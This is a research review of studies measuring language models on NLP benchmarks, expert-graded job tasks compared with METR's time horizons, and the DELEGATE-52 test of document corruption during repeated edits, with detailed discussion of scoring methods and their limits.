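The averages depend heavily on one dataset, GoEmotions. Five of the eight emotion-related tasks are versions of it, and counting it only once gives an average loss of 17.9% over the remaining 21 tasks. The emotion tasks also account for the whole difference between pragmatic tasks, which had an average loss of 32.6%, and semantic tasks, which had an average loss of 12.9%. The eight pragmatic tasks that do not involve emotion averaged 12.6%, though losses within that group varied, with 6.9% on sarcasm and 16.9% on spam.

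Dividing by the specialised score also makes shortfalls look larger on hard tasks. ChatGPT was 14 points behind on emojis and almost 17 points behind on spam, yet its emoji loss is more than twice as large. Someone who wants a spam filter might care more that the specialised system was 0.6 points short of a perfect score and ChatGPT was 17.3 points short. Kocoń and colleagues report that loss rose with difficulty (a correlation of 0.46), but they define difficulty as 100% minus the specialised score. Some of the correlation may arise because a low specialised score raises both numbers.

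In 300 of the question-answering cases, the passage did not contain the answer. ChatGPT recognised this in only 76 of them and answered the other 224 anyway.

### GPT-4 and changes to the prompt

Kocoń and colleagues could test GPT-4 on only five tasks, because OpenAI limited users to 25 prompts every three hours. With the same prompts, GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on the three semantic tasks, by 3.2 points on TextEntail, 7.1 on answering questions about a passage and 9.9 on working out what pronouns refer to. It did slightly worse on Reddit emotions (23.1 against 25.6) and Polish reviews (41.0 against 44.1). GPT-4 still trailed the specialised system on all five tasks, though by less than a point on TextEntail.

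Rewording the prompt sometimes mattered more than changing the model. ChatGPT's 42% loss on Polish reviews came from one particular prompt, and an alternative raised its score from 44.1 to 58.9, which would cut the loss to 23%. All four alternatives for TextEntail lowered the score, by 7 to 13 points. The team ran these later tests through OpenAI's official interface, so a difference in the model or its settings may explain part of the change.

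### When people disagree about the label

One text in the survey reported that a footballer was shortlisted for an award. ChatGPT labeled it positive because being shortlisted is generally an achievement. Kocoń and colleagues consider the news neutral in itself, and a rival's fans might dislike it. A mismatch with a dataset's label can have several causes. ChatGPT may have misread the text. It may have given the view of most readers when the annotator held a minority view. Or the task may be to predict one person's reaction, and ChatGPT may have no information about that person.

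A psychologist and a linguist reviewed 100 mismatches from each of four datasets to see how often ChatGPT's answers were defensible. They could accept either label, both or neither.

| Dataset | Both acceptable | Only the dataset's label | Only ChatGPT's label | Neither, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive comments | 21 | 48 | 31 | 0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 26 | 44 | 30 | 0 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 45 | 16 | 28 | 11 |
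| Unhealthy conversations | 24 | 19 | 57 | 0 |

On Reddit emotions, the experts accepted ChatGPT's answer in 73 of 100 cases where it differed from the dataset's label, so its very low score there overstates how often it gave an unreasonable answer. But on aggression and tweets, nearly half of the mismatches were plain errors by ChatGPT. Accepting a proposed label is also a lower standard than choosing it oneself. The experts did not review the specialised systems' mismatches, so we can't tell how much of the gap between those systems and ChatGPT would remain if all acceptable answers were counted as correct.

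A model that knows only the majority view can't correctly predict every individual's label. If three of five annotators label a comment "annoyance" and two label it "amusement", the best single guess is "annoyance", which is wrong for two of the five. To address this, Kocoń and colleagues gave ChatGPT up to three comments that the same annotator had already labelled. With three, its accuracy on GoEmotions rose by 4.08 percentage points compared with no examples, but its macro-F1 fell from 23.7 to 23.4. It may have improved on common emotions but not on rare ones. A specialised personalised system scored 66.1. Three comments are very little evidence of how someone uses 28 labels, so this is a weak test of whether a chatbot can learn a reader's views.

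Later researchers have separated these aims. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with one task for predicting how annotators divide over the labels and another for predicting each annotator's choice. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, report that a model can effectively predict individual annotators' choices when its prompt includes labelled examples. For group opinions, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, identify conditions in which a model predicts a group's overall view better than human annotators do, even annotators from that group. But Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, point out that models do not represent all groups equally well.

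One way to find clearer errors when annotators disagree is to count how often a model predicts an emotion that no annotator chose, as *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) proposes. Another is to look at texts on which all annotators agreed. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that these make up only 13.6% of the comments in GoEmotions. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open-weight models to label each comment 40 times, then compared the spread of answers with the annotators' labels on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On the comments with full agreement, the four models scored between 0.31 and 0.56. A RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions scored 0.10, though it may have seen some of these comments in training. The general models therefore have a weakness on this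 dataset that annotator disagreement cannot explain.

### A survey of 20 datasets

In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in June 2023 on 20 datasets, 13 of them about reasoning. They found it weak at *sequence tagging*, which means labelling individual words or phrases. For example, in named entity recognition, where a system marks the names of people, places, organisations and other things, ChatGPT had an F1 of 53.2, compared with 94.6 for the best specialised system. It did fairly well on people (87.2) but failed almost entirely on the "miscellaneous" category (4.1).

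Some of these failures came from different definitions of a named entity. For instance, ChatGPT marked "Bowling" as miscellaneous, while the dataset left it unmarked. The set-up also affected scores. In *DE-NER* (2026), GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model family that Qin and colleagues tested, scored 70.6 on the same dataset with another simple prompt, still far below the specialised systems.

Both surveys tested ChatGPT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with opposite results. Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT beat the best earlier result by 78.9% to 63.1%, while Kocoń and colleagues found that it lost by 71.4% to 83.2%. The results differ mainly because the two teams chose different systems to represent the best. Qin and colleagues also told ChatGPT to think step by step, and without that instruction it scored only 23.8%. Whether a chatbot trails "the best system" on a task therefore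 depends partly on how thoroughly the testers searched for that system.

### The same kinds of task in 2025 and 2026

In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo was consistently worse than a fine-tuned model (one given further training on labelled examples of the task), but some newer general models matched or beat the fine-tuned model without such training.

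Leading models have largely overcome the weakness in choosing word senses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on a corrected version of a standard benchmark, and the best reached 95.6%. ChatGPT's 73.3 in 2023 is not directly comparable, because that survey used the older labels and a different measure. But the corrections can't explain so large a change, since they altered or removed only 267 labels in a test set of several thousand. The leading models now score so closely that the remaining label errors can decide their ranking. Even professional lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hardest items (a kappa of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

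Tagging has improved, but general models still have trouble without examples. *IntLawNER* (2026) covers names of treaties, cases and other references in international law. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 with instructions alone and 86.1 after seeing five examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.8 points from the examples. Such large gains suggest that the models could already find the references but needed examples to match the dataset's conventions for where each one begins and ends. On 13 German datasets in *NER-D* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and three small open-weight models averaged only 43 to 51 without examples. The scoring required exact matches, and stronger models might do better.

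Fine-tuning removes most of this weakness. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the dataset Qin and colleagues used. The best scored 93.9, about level with specialised taggers. Output format still made a large difference, with the models averaging 93.6 when they put brackets around the names in the text but 61.6 when they had to give each name's character position. The low score reflects difficulty counting positions more than recognising names.

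Results on emotion classification now depend on the dataset. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on ten datasets reduced to joy, sadness, anger and fear. With its reasoning turned off and no labelled examples, GPT-6 Luna averaged about one point less than a small model fine-tuned on each dataset. It scored 85.4 to the small model's 71.2 on German Reddit posts, but 56.3 to 77.8 on GoEmotions, a loss of 28% by Kocoń and colleagues' formula. That loss can't be compared directly with the 52% of 2023, because choosing among four emotions is easier than choosing among 28 labels.

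The small model's advantage did not carry over to other data. When Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned it on one dataset and tested it on another, its average score fell from 71.7 to 55.3, well below GPT-6 Luna's 70.6. Much of what it had learned was evidently how one dataset's annotators used their labels, such as when they called a comment neutral. In 2023 ChatGPT assigned emotions to most of the comments that GoEmotions annotators had marked as neutral, and Inoshita and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still use "neutral" less often than the annotators do.

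Some errors remain even when the test leaves less room for such habits. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) uses 1,000 sentences that describe an emotional situation without naming the emotion. GPT-5.5 scored highest of seven models, with 67.3. It found 95.9% of the sentences about relief, but it used the label so often that only 42.2% of its "relief" answers were right.

A company with its own categories may still do better to train a small model if it has enough labelled examples. Piccolo and colleagues had almost 25,000 comments from GoEmotions for training. Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, had about 1,000 labelled sentences. In their tests, the best general model scored 64.2 with a few examples in its prompt, compared with 45.0 for the best basic fine-tuned system. Adding reviews written by a language model and giving rare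 emotions more weight in training raised a fine-tuned model's score to about 59.

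## Workers grade AI output on 6,648 job tasks

The datasets in the ChatGPT surveys came with fixed answers, so a program could do the grading, but most paid work has no fixed answer. A training plan, for example, is good enough if the people who need it can use it, and someone who has done the job is well placed to judge that. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the MIT FutureTech research group collected more than 60,000 such judgements. The figures here come from the paper's July 2026 version.

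The paper's title names two ways AI could take over tasks. In a crashing wave, models go within a short time from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, models improve gradually at almost all tasks at once, so workers would have much more warning than in a wave.

### From task statement to score

The team started with 18,786 task statements from O*NET. GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only language model would save an average worker on each one, and the team kept the 11,768 statements (62.6%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each task, each no longer than about 150 words. It also checked that every instance covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a written answer and included all the necessary information. The team dropped 232 tasks with too few valid instances.

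In one instance, a restaurant's till has just failed and a waiter has to write three bills for a party of five, with 8% tax on food, 10% on alcohol and half-price starters before 6 p.m. Two of the bills share a $12 portion of calamari. The discount brings it down to $6, so each bill should show $3. The rater noticed that one model had charged $6 on both, which made each bill $3.24 too high after tax.

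The models were 41 systems released between June 2023 and August 2025, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5. All received the same prompt, which limited answers to 700 words, and five of the 41 answered each instance. The team recruited raters in the United States through the survey platform Prolific and required at least six months' experience in the occupation. Raters did not know that AI had written the answers. They first confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative, and then scored the five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them:

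| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable as delivered, as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable as delivered, better than an average worker's |

The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. The final dataset has 60,845 scores on 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks, with one or two instances per task.

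### Success by quality and type of job

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These averages mix GPT-5 with much weaker models from 2023, so they don't describe any one model a company might choose. The table shows the share of answers scoring at least 7 in six of the 22 job families.

| Job family | Scores collected | Success rate | Average task duration (hours) |
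|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | 1.3 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 |

The screening removed tasks that are mainly physical, so the 69.0% at the top covers only the part of a mechanic's job that a written answer can address. The legal figure comes from only about 120 instances. Different people also rated each family, and lawyers may be stricter raters than mechanics. The study therefore can't show how much of the 19-point gap comes from the models.

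The results show in which families raters rejected more answers, but a reader can't tell from a score of 4 what went wrong. The raters' remarks on the published examples are more informative. In one example, a model asked to design a training session wrote headings for a reference guide and a quiz but put nothing under them.

### The success-by-duration curve

Raters also estimated how long each instance would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% of estimates ran from half an hour to 25 hours. Mertens and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps predicted success between 0 and 100%:

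success = Λ(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T), where Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

T is the task's duration. The expression in brackets is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each tenfold increase in duration lowers the log-odds by 0.27. When the success rate is near 60%, that is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points.

The paper does not print a unit beside the formula, but it must be minutes. For the median task, 165 minutes gives 60%, matching the overall average, while 2.75 hours would give 71%. Three of the published instances then come out as follows:

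- The restaurant bills take 5 minutes. The log-odds are 1.02 − 0.27 × 0.70 = 0.83, so predicted success is 70%.
- A status presentation for a software project takes 4 hours, or 240 minutes. The log-odds are 0.38 and predicted success is 59%.
- A nine-month leadership programme takes a week to design. Counting a week as seven 24-hour days, as the paper appears to do, gives 48%. A 40-hour week would give 53%.

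The week-long task is about 2,000 times as long as the five-minute one, but its predicted success is only 22 points lower. In 11 of the 22 job families, the slope did not differ reliably from zero, though some of those families had too little data to rule out a moderate decline.

Larger models had a steeper slope (−0.32) than smaller ones (−0.23), because their advantage was greatest on short tasks. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every duration. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Gains ranged from 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, which is the study's main evidence for a rising tide.

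### METR's steeper curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the testing nonprofit updates with new measurements, uses the same kind of curve but gets a very different shape. Agents with tools attempt tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear success criteria that a program can check. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a task takes a human when the curve predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 this was 2 hours 17 minutes. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put the model's 80% point at 25 minutes.

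Two points determine a logistic curve. GPT-5's log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0 as the duration rises from 25 to 137 minutes, a slope of −1.88 per tenfold increase. The next table compares that curve with MIT FutureTech's. The middle column uses the study's trend for leading models, evaluated at August 2025, when GPT-5 came out.

| Human duration | All 41 models, job tasks | Leading models, August 2025, job tasks | GPT-5, METR's tasks |
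|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 78% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 74% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 68% | 39% |
| 16 hours | 55% | 64% | 17% |

The time horizon is a poor summary when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. On the job tasks, the leading models' 80% time horizon never exceeded about five minutes, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. But their 50% horizon in August 2025 works out at 54 days of round-the-clock work, which is far longer than any task in the data and hundreds of times longer than on METR's tasks.

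Doubling times also depend on the slope. In MIT FutureTech's trend, the log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year at any given task duration. On a curve with a slope of −0.308, doubling the duration lowers the log-odds by 0.308 × log₁₀ 2 = 0.093, which models make up in 0.093 / 0.411 years, or 2.7 months. With GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of more than 16 months. When it introduced its current set of tasks, METR (2026) reported a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. The 2.7-month figure therefore doesn't show that models are improving faster at office work than at software. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate.

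### What could explain the difference

One possible explanation is that METR's data includes very short tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest ones, the slope for METR's data hardly changed, going from −1.08 to −0.99. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, within METR's own tasks, difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. But it rises steadily beyond that, and most of the job tasks take between 1 and 10 hours.

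Mertens and colleagues think the type of task matters more. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, while job tasks often have many acceptable answers. The form of the work may matter more than its subject, since computer and mathematical jobs have a slope of only −0.29 in the MIT data, not a steep decline. METR's agents have to build something that passes a check, while the models in the MIT study wrote up to 700 words.

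A more specific explanation is sequential dependence. If one wrong step in a long chain ruins the result, even a small error rate makes failure likely, as it does when a model has to get 1,000 items right. METR looks for tasks like this. It would not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, and its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. By contrast, a leadership programme takes a week partly because it has many parts, and a weak paragraph on budgets does not ruin the one on coaching.

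Mertens and colleagues model this by assuming that a task of duration T requires N₀ × T^γ dependent steps, and that the number of steps an AI model can sustain varies from case to case with a spread σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope is then −γ/σ. The curve is flatter if γ is small, meaning that longer tasks do not have much longer chains of dependent steps. But it is also flatter if σ is large, meaning that success depends mostly on things other than length, so we can't tell from the slope alone how dependent the steps are.

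Inconsistent grading would also flatten the curve. Suppose raters accept 30% of bad answers and reject 10% of good ones. A real fall in the share of good answers from 94% to 17% would then look like a fall from 86% to 40%. Errors of that size would still leave a much steeper curve than the one in the study, unless raters also become more lenient as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues consider noise in the scores unlikely to affect their estimates much.

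The durations are uncertain too, since nobody timed a person doing the tasks. The team simulated errors in the durations and found that they could turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27 only if the median error was a factor of 5.5, which it calls implausibly large. But the simulation adds errors to the reported durations as if those were correct. If the reported durations already contain the errors, some of their spread comes from those errors, and smaller errors could change the slope by the same amount. A rough calculation from that spread, assuming that the errors are unrelated to a task's true duration, gives a median error of a factor of about 2.4.

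METR (2026) reported something similar in a note on its modelling assumptions, where 80% of its own duration estimates were within a factor of four of the true value, which corresponds to a median error of about a factor of two. If the MIT raters were equally accurate, the true slope would be around −0.5. Duration errors could explain a good part of the gap with METR, but probably not all of it, especially as a similar correction would also make METR's slopes steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that errors in human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 while changing its doubling times by less than 10%.

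A week-long estimate may also be for a different job from the one the model did. A person designing the leadership programme would probably interview managers, look up costs and revise drafts. The model was given the facts and had to write a description of the programme. If raters estimated the time for the whole job but graded only the description, long tasks would look easier than they are. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. They also note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, but the answers could equally have been short because the instances required only an outline.

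### How far to trust the success rates

The screening raises the average because it keeps tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would help. The test leaves out opening files, using software and going back and forth with colleagues. A company that has to gather the facts for each request itself should expect less than 60%. GPT-5 also wrote the task instances that it and the other models answered, which may have favoured models that would have written similar ones.

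The raters graded no human answers, so those who gave an 8 were comparing the text with what they imagined an average worker would produce. Nobody knows what share of human answers the same raters would have passed. If it were 75%, a model's 60% would look quite good. GDPval, an earlier test covering 44 occupations, did compare models' output with work by people.

Almost every instance had only one rater, so the study doesn't measure how often two people with the same job would agree. Raters also predicted a manager's verdict without facing consequences for being wrong. Reassuringly, raters who failed one of the four attention checks produced nearly the same slope as those who failed none. The slope was also shallow both for early participants, who saw the five answers in a fixed order, and for later ones, who saw them in random order (−0.36 and −0.24).

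Some errors are hard to spot by reading. One highly rated answer was a weekend staff rota for a hotel that gave a total of 514 working hours, against a limit of 760. The total is correct, but checking it requires adding up 35 entries across three days. A rater with four more answers to read might well accept the total without checking it, and would then miss any error.

### Gradual or sudden improvement

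Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, leading models will produce minimally sufficient work 88% to 97% of the time on most of these tasks. They multiply the odds of success by e^0.411, or about 1.5, every year. The median task starts at a 56.6% success rate in the second quarter of 2024, or odds of 1.3 to 1. By the start of 2030, its odds are about 14 to 1, or 93%.

An earlier version of the study had more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes its forecast as 80% to 95% by 2029. Another year of growth at the July rate would raise that to 86% to 97%, so the much larger dataset barely changed the prediction. But the July forecast assumes that a trend measured over little more than a year will continue for more than four more years. It also assumes that success approaches 100%.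 If raters would reject one answer in ten regardless of quality, the curve would level off at 90%.

The team calls its forecast an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. Progress could also speed up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's time horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, if success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, moving from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours would raise success on four-hour tasks from 39% to 71%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 came out about six months apart, so a software engineer could reasonably see progress as sudden, even if an office manager sees it as gradual.

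METR has since extended its tests towards the kind of work that the MIT raters judged. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that progress on work relevant to AI research was fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker where the work calls for judgement. Models also designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

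METR also warns against applying its horizons to all jobs, because its tasks are cleaner than most real work and its agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar case with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The MIT study doesn't yet cover current systems, since its newest models date from August 2025.

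## DELEGATE-52: repeated document editing in 52 professions

The MIT raters judged new text that a model had written from a short brief. Much office work instead involves changing part of an existing document while keeping most of it the same. A bookkeeper who asks a model to reorganise a ledger needs every payment to remain in it, and may ask for a different change the next day. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well models preserve documents over a long series of such requests. Their test set, DELEGATE-52, came out of Microsoft Research in April 2026 and covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, film subtitles and weaving patterns. The name refers to users who delegate work to a model and lack the time or expertise to review every change.

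### An edit and its inverse

Laban and colleagues can grade edited documents without the reference answer or expert usually required, because every edit in their test has an inverse. The model receives a document and an instruction to change it. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it receives its own output and an instruction to reverse the change. Perfect edits would restore the original document, so a program can grade the result by comparing it with the original. Machine translation researchers had long used the same method, translating a text into another language and back.

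One of the documents is a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the backward instruction is to merge the files into one ledger sorted by date. Suppose the ledger has 200 entries and the model leaves out six while splitting it. The merge can't restore them, so the final ledger has 194. If the model also copies a $150 payment as $510, the final ledger contains that error too. Other edits to this ledger include converting the amounts to euros and rewriting it in Beancount, another accounting format.

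Some edits remove information needed to reverse them. For example, rearranging the sections of a report loses their original order, so the instruction also requires the model to record that order in a separate file.

Each round trip should end where it began, so testers can run many in a row. The main experiment used ten round trips per document, which makes 20 edits, or "interactions". The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

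RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

where s is the original document, ŝ_{k/2} is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1.

DELEGATE-52 has 310 *work environments*, about six per domain. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a handful of edits (2,125 in all), and some distractor files, which cover a related topic but aren't involved in the edits. The ledger's distractors include a chart of accounts and the club's expense policy. Most environments have fewer than ten edits, so the later round trips repeat earlier edits in a new order.

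### Scoring a recipe

A general-purpose text comparison might penalise a model for writing "0.2 kg of butter" in place of "200 g" and hardly notice a change to "800 g". Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate scoring program for each domain. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, compares each part with the original, and combines the results:

score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

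If a model preserves 90% of the ingredients, all of the steps and half of the tips, the recipe scores 0.36 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.86. Converting the units correctly or reordering the ingredient list does not lower the score.

The score measures how much content survives, which can be very different from how much harm the errors do. If a recipe has ten equally weighted ingredients, getting one completely wrong lowers the score by four points, whether it is the parsley on top or the baking powder.

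To check the programs, the researchers removed parts of documents and required the score to fall at least in proportion. They also compared the programs with general-purpose graders. When the edited document was about as long as the original, ratings by GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores. Laban and colleagues report that model graders tended to be too generous to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. However, this comparison assumes that the programs' scores are correct. The low correlation shows that the two kinds of grader disagree, and the evidence that the programs are better comes mainly from the researchers' inspection of outputs.

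### Results for 19 models

The 19 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. After 20 interactions, their average score was about 50%. The best three were Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1%) and GPT-5.4 (71.5%), which lost 25 points on average.

Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains, and no other model was ready in more. The 98% standard would be too low for some work, since a 200-entry ledger could meet it with several wrong payments.

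Models generally did better on code and other highly structured files than on prose. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, average scores ranged from 97.3% for science and engineering documents to 89.9% for everyday ones such as recipes. Scores were higher for documents with many repeated phrases and lower for those that read like natural language. This may be because developers can automatically check models' answers when training them on code and structured data.

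Gaps between domains may also arise partly because some scoring programs are stricter than others. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, titled *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, one reader asked whether the strong Python results were due to how the Python program scores documents. The study can't rule this out, because each domain has its own program and only about six documents.

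OpenAI's models improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, kept 71.5%. GPT-5.4 is among the newest models in the study, so these scores don't directly measure models released since then.

### A few large failures do most of the damage

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after its first round trip. If it had lost the same fraction of the remaining content each time, it would have scored 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, after ten round trips. Its actual score was 71.5%. All 19 models finished with higher scores than a constant loss rate would predict.

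| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Constant-loss prediction for 20 | Actual score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% | 79.5% |
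| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 1% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

One reason is that the losses are uneven. If three-quarters of the documents came through every round trip intact, the rest would have to keep only 77.2% each time to bring the average down to 94.3%. After ten round trips, those documents would be down to about 8%, but the others would still be perfect, so the average would be 77%. GPT-5.4's actual score lies between this figure and the 56% that equal losses everywhere would produce.

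The individual runs are very uneven. Laban and colleagues define a *critical failure* as a round trip in which the score falls by at least 10 points. Such failures caused 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, 86% of the losses of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and up to 97% for the weakest model. GPT-5.4 had no critical failure in 45% of its runs. In the rest, critical failures lowered the score by an average of 48 points (26.4 points per run overall, divided by 0.552, the share of runs with a critical failure). Smaller errors lowered its score by only about 6 points per run.

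GPT-5.4 may therefore make several edits almost perfectly and then ruin a large part of the file in one edit, rather than losing about 3% of the document each time. Spot-checking the first few edits would often give false reassurance.

The risk of a critical failure also fell as the runs went on. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had one. Among runs with no earlier critical failure, about 8% had one in the sixth round trip and 4% in the tenth. If the risk had stayed at 13.9%, 78% of runs would have had a critical failure by the end. The decline may be because some documents are easy for the model and because many edits in the later round trips were repeats.

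A critical failure can occur even when little text is missing. In early testing, the researchers found outputs with the right content that scored badly because the scoring programs could not read their formatting. They changed the programs to tolerate common variations, but expect some of these errors to remain. In a strict format, though, one misplaced bracket may actually make a file unusable.

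Short tests were a fair guide to the overall ranking. The same three models ranked highest after two interactions and after 20, and the same three ranked lowest. But short tests could miss large differences between individual models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after two interactions but almost 16 points apart after 20.

### New edits, larger documents and irrelevant files

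The researchers varied the conditions for a few OpenAI models. GPT-5.4's scores were:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Various edits, one document per domain | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| One edit repeated, same documents | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens, five domains | 97.3% | 91.4% |
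| Documents of 10,000 tokens, five domains | 90.1% | 59.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost much more content when the edits varied. It kept 87% of the content when it repeated one edit and its inverse ten times, but 67% when it made several different edits to the same documents. An edit may do most of its harm the first time. If splitting the ledger drops the notes attached to the payments, splitting it again does no further damage because no notes are left. The main experiment repeats some edits, so Laban and colleagues expect that ten different ones would have caused larger losses.

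In a longer experiment, the researchers repeated the existing edits to reach 100 interactions. GPT-5.4's score fell to 72.9% after 20 interactions, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. The damage slowed but never stopped, and the other three models in this experiment followed the same pattern.

Each additional 1,000 tokens in a document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. A longer ledger has more entries to get wrong, much as longer batches of reviews led to more wrong totals in the counting tests. These figures come from only five domains, where the documents were lists, such as calendars and playlists, that the researchers could shorten without making them incoherent. With so few documents, the early scores were erratic. After two interactions, documents of 6,000 tokens scored higher than those of 1,000, but after 20, scores fell steadily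 as documents got longer.

Removing the distractor files made little difference at first, but it raised the final scores of four models by about 3 to 8 points. Users can do the same by giving the model only the files needed for the task.

### Would better tools prevent the damage?

In the main experiment, the model received all the files in its prompt and wrote out the edited ones in full. Four OpenAI models also worked as agents in a simple harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python programs. All four did worse as agents. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 lost about 3 more points, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 lost 8 to 9 more, even though the agents could avoid the distractor files by not opening them.

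The result surprised Simon Willison, a software developer. He examined the harness and described its read and write tools on Hacker News as "just round-tripping with an extra step". A model that uses the write tool has to reproduce every line that should stay the same. Modern coding agents have tools that replace or insert a passage without rewriting the rest of the file. Willison expects that an experienced engineer could raise the scores by improving the harness.

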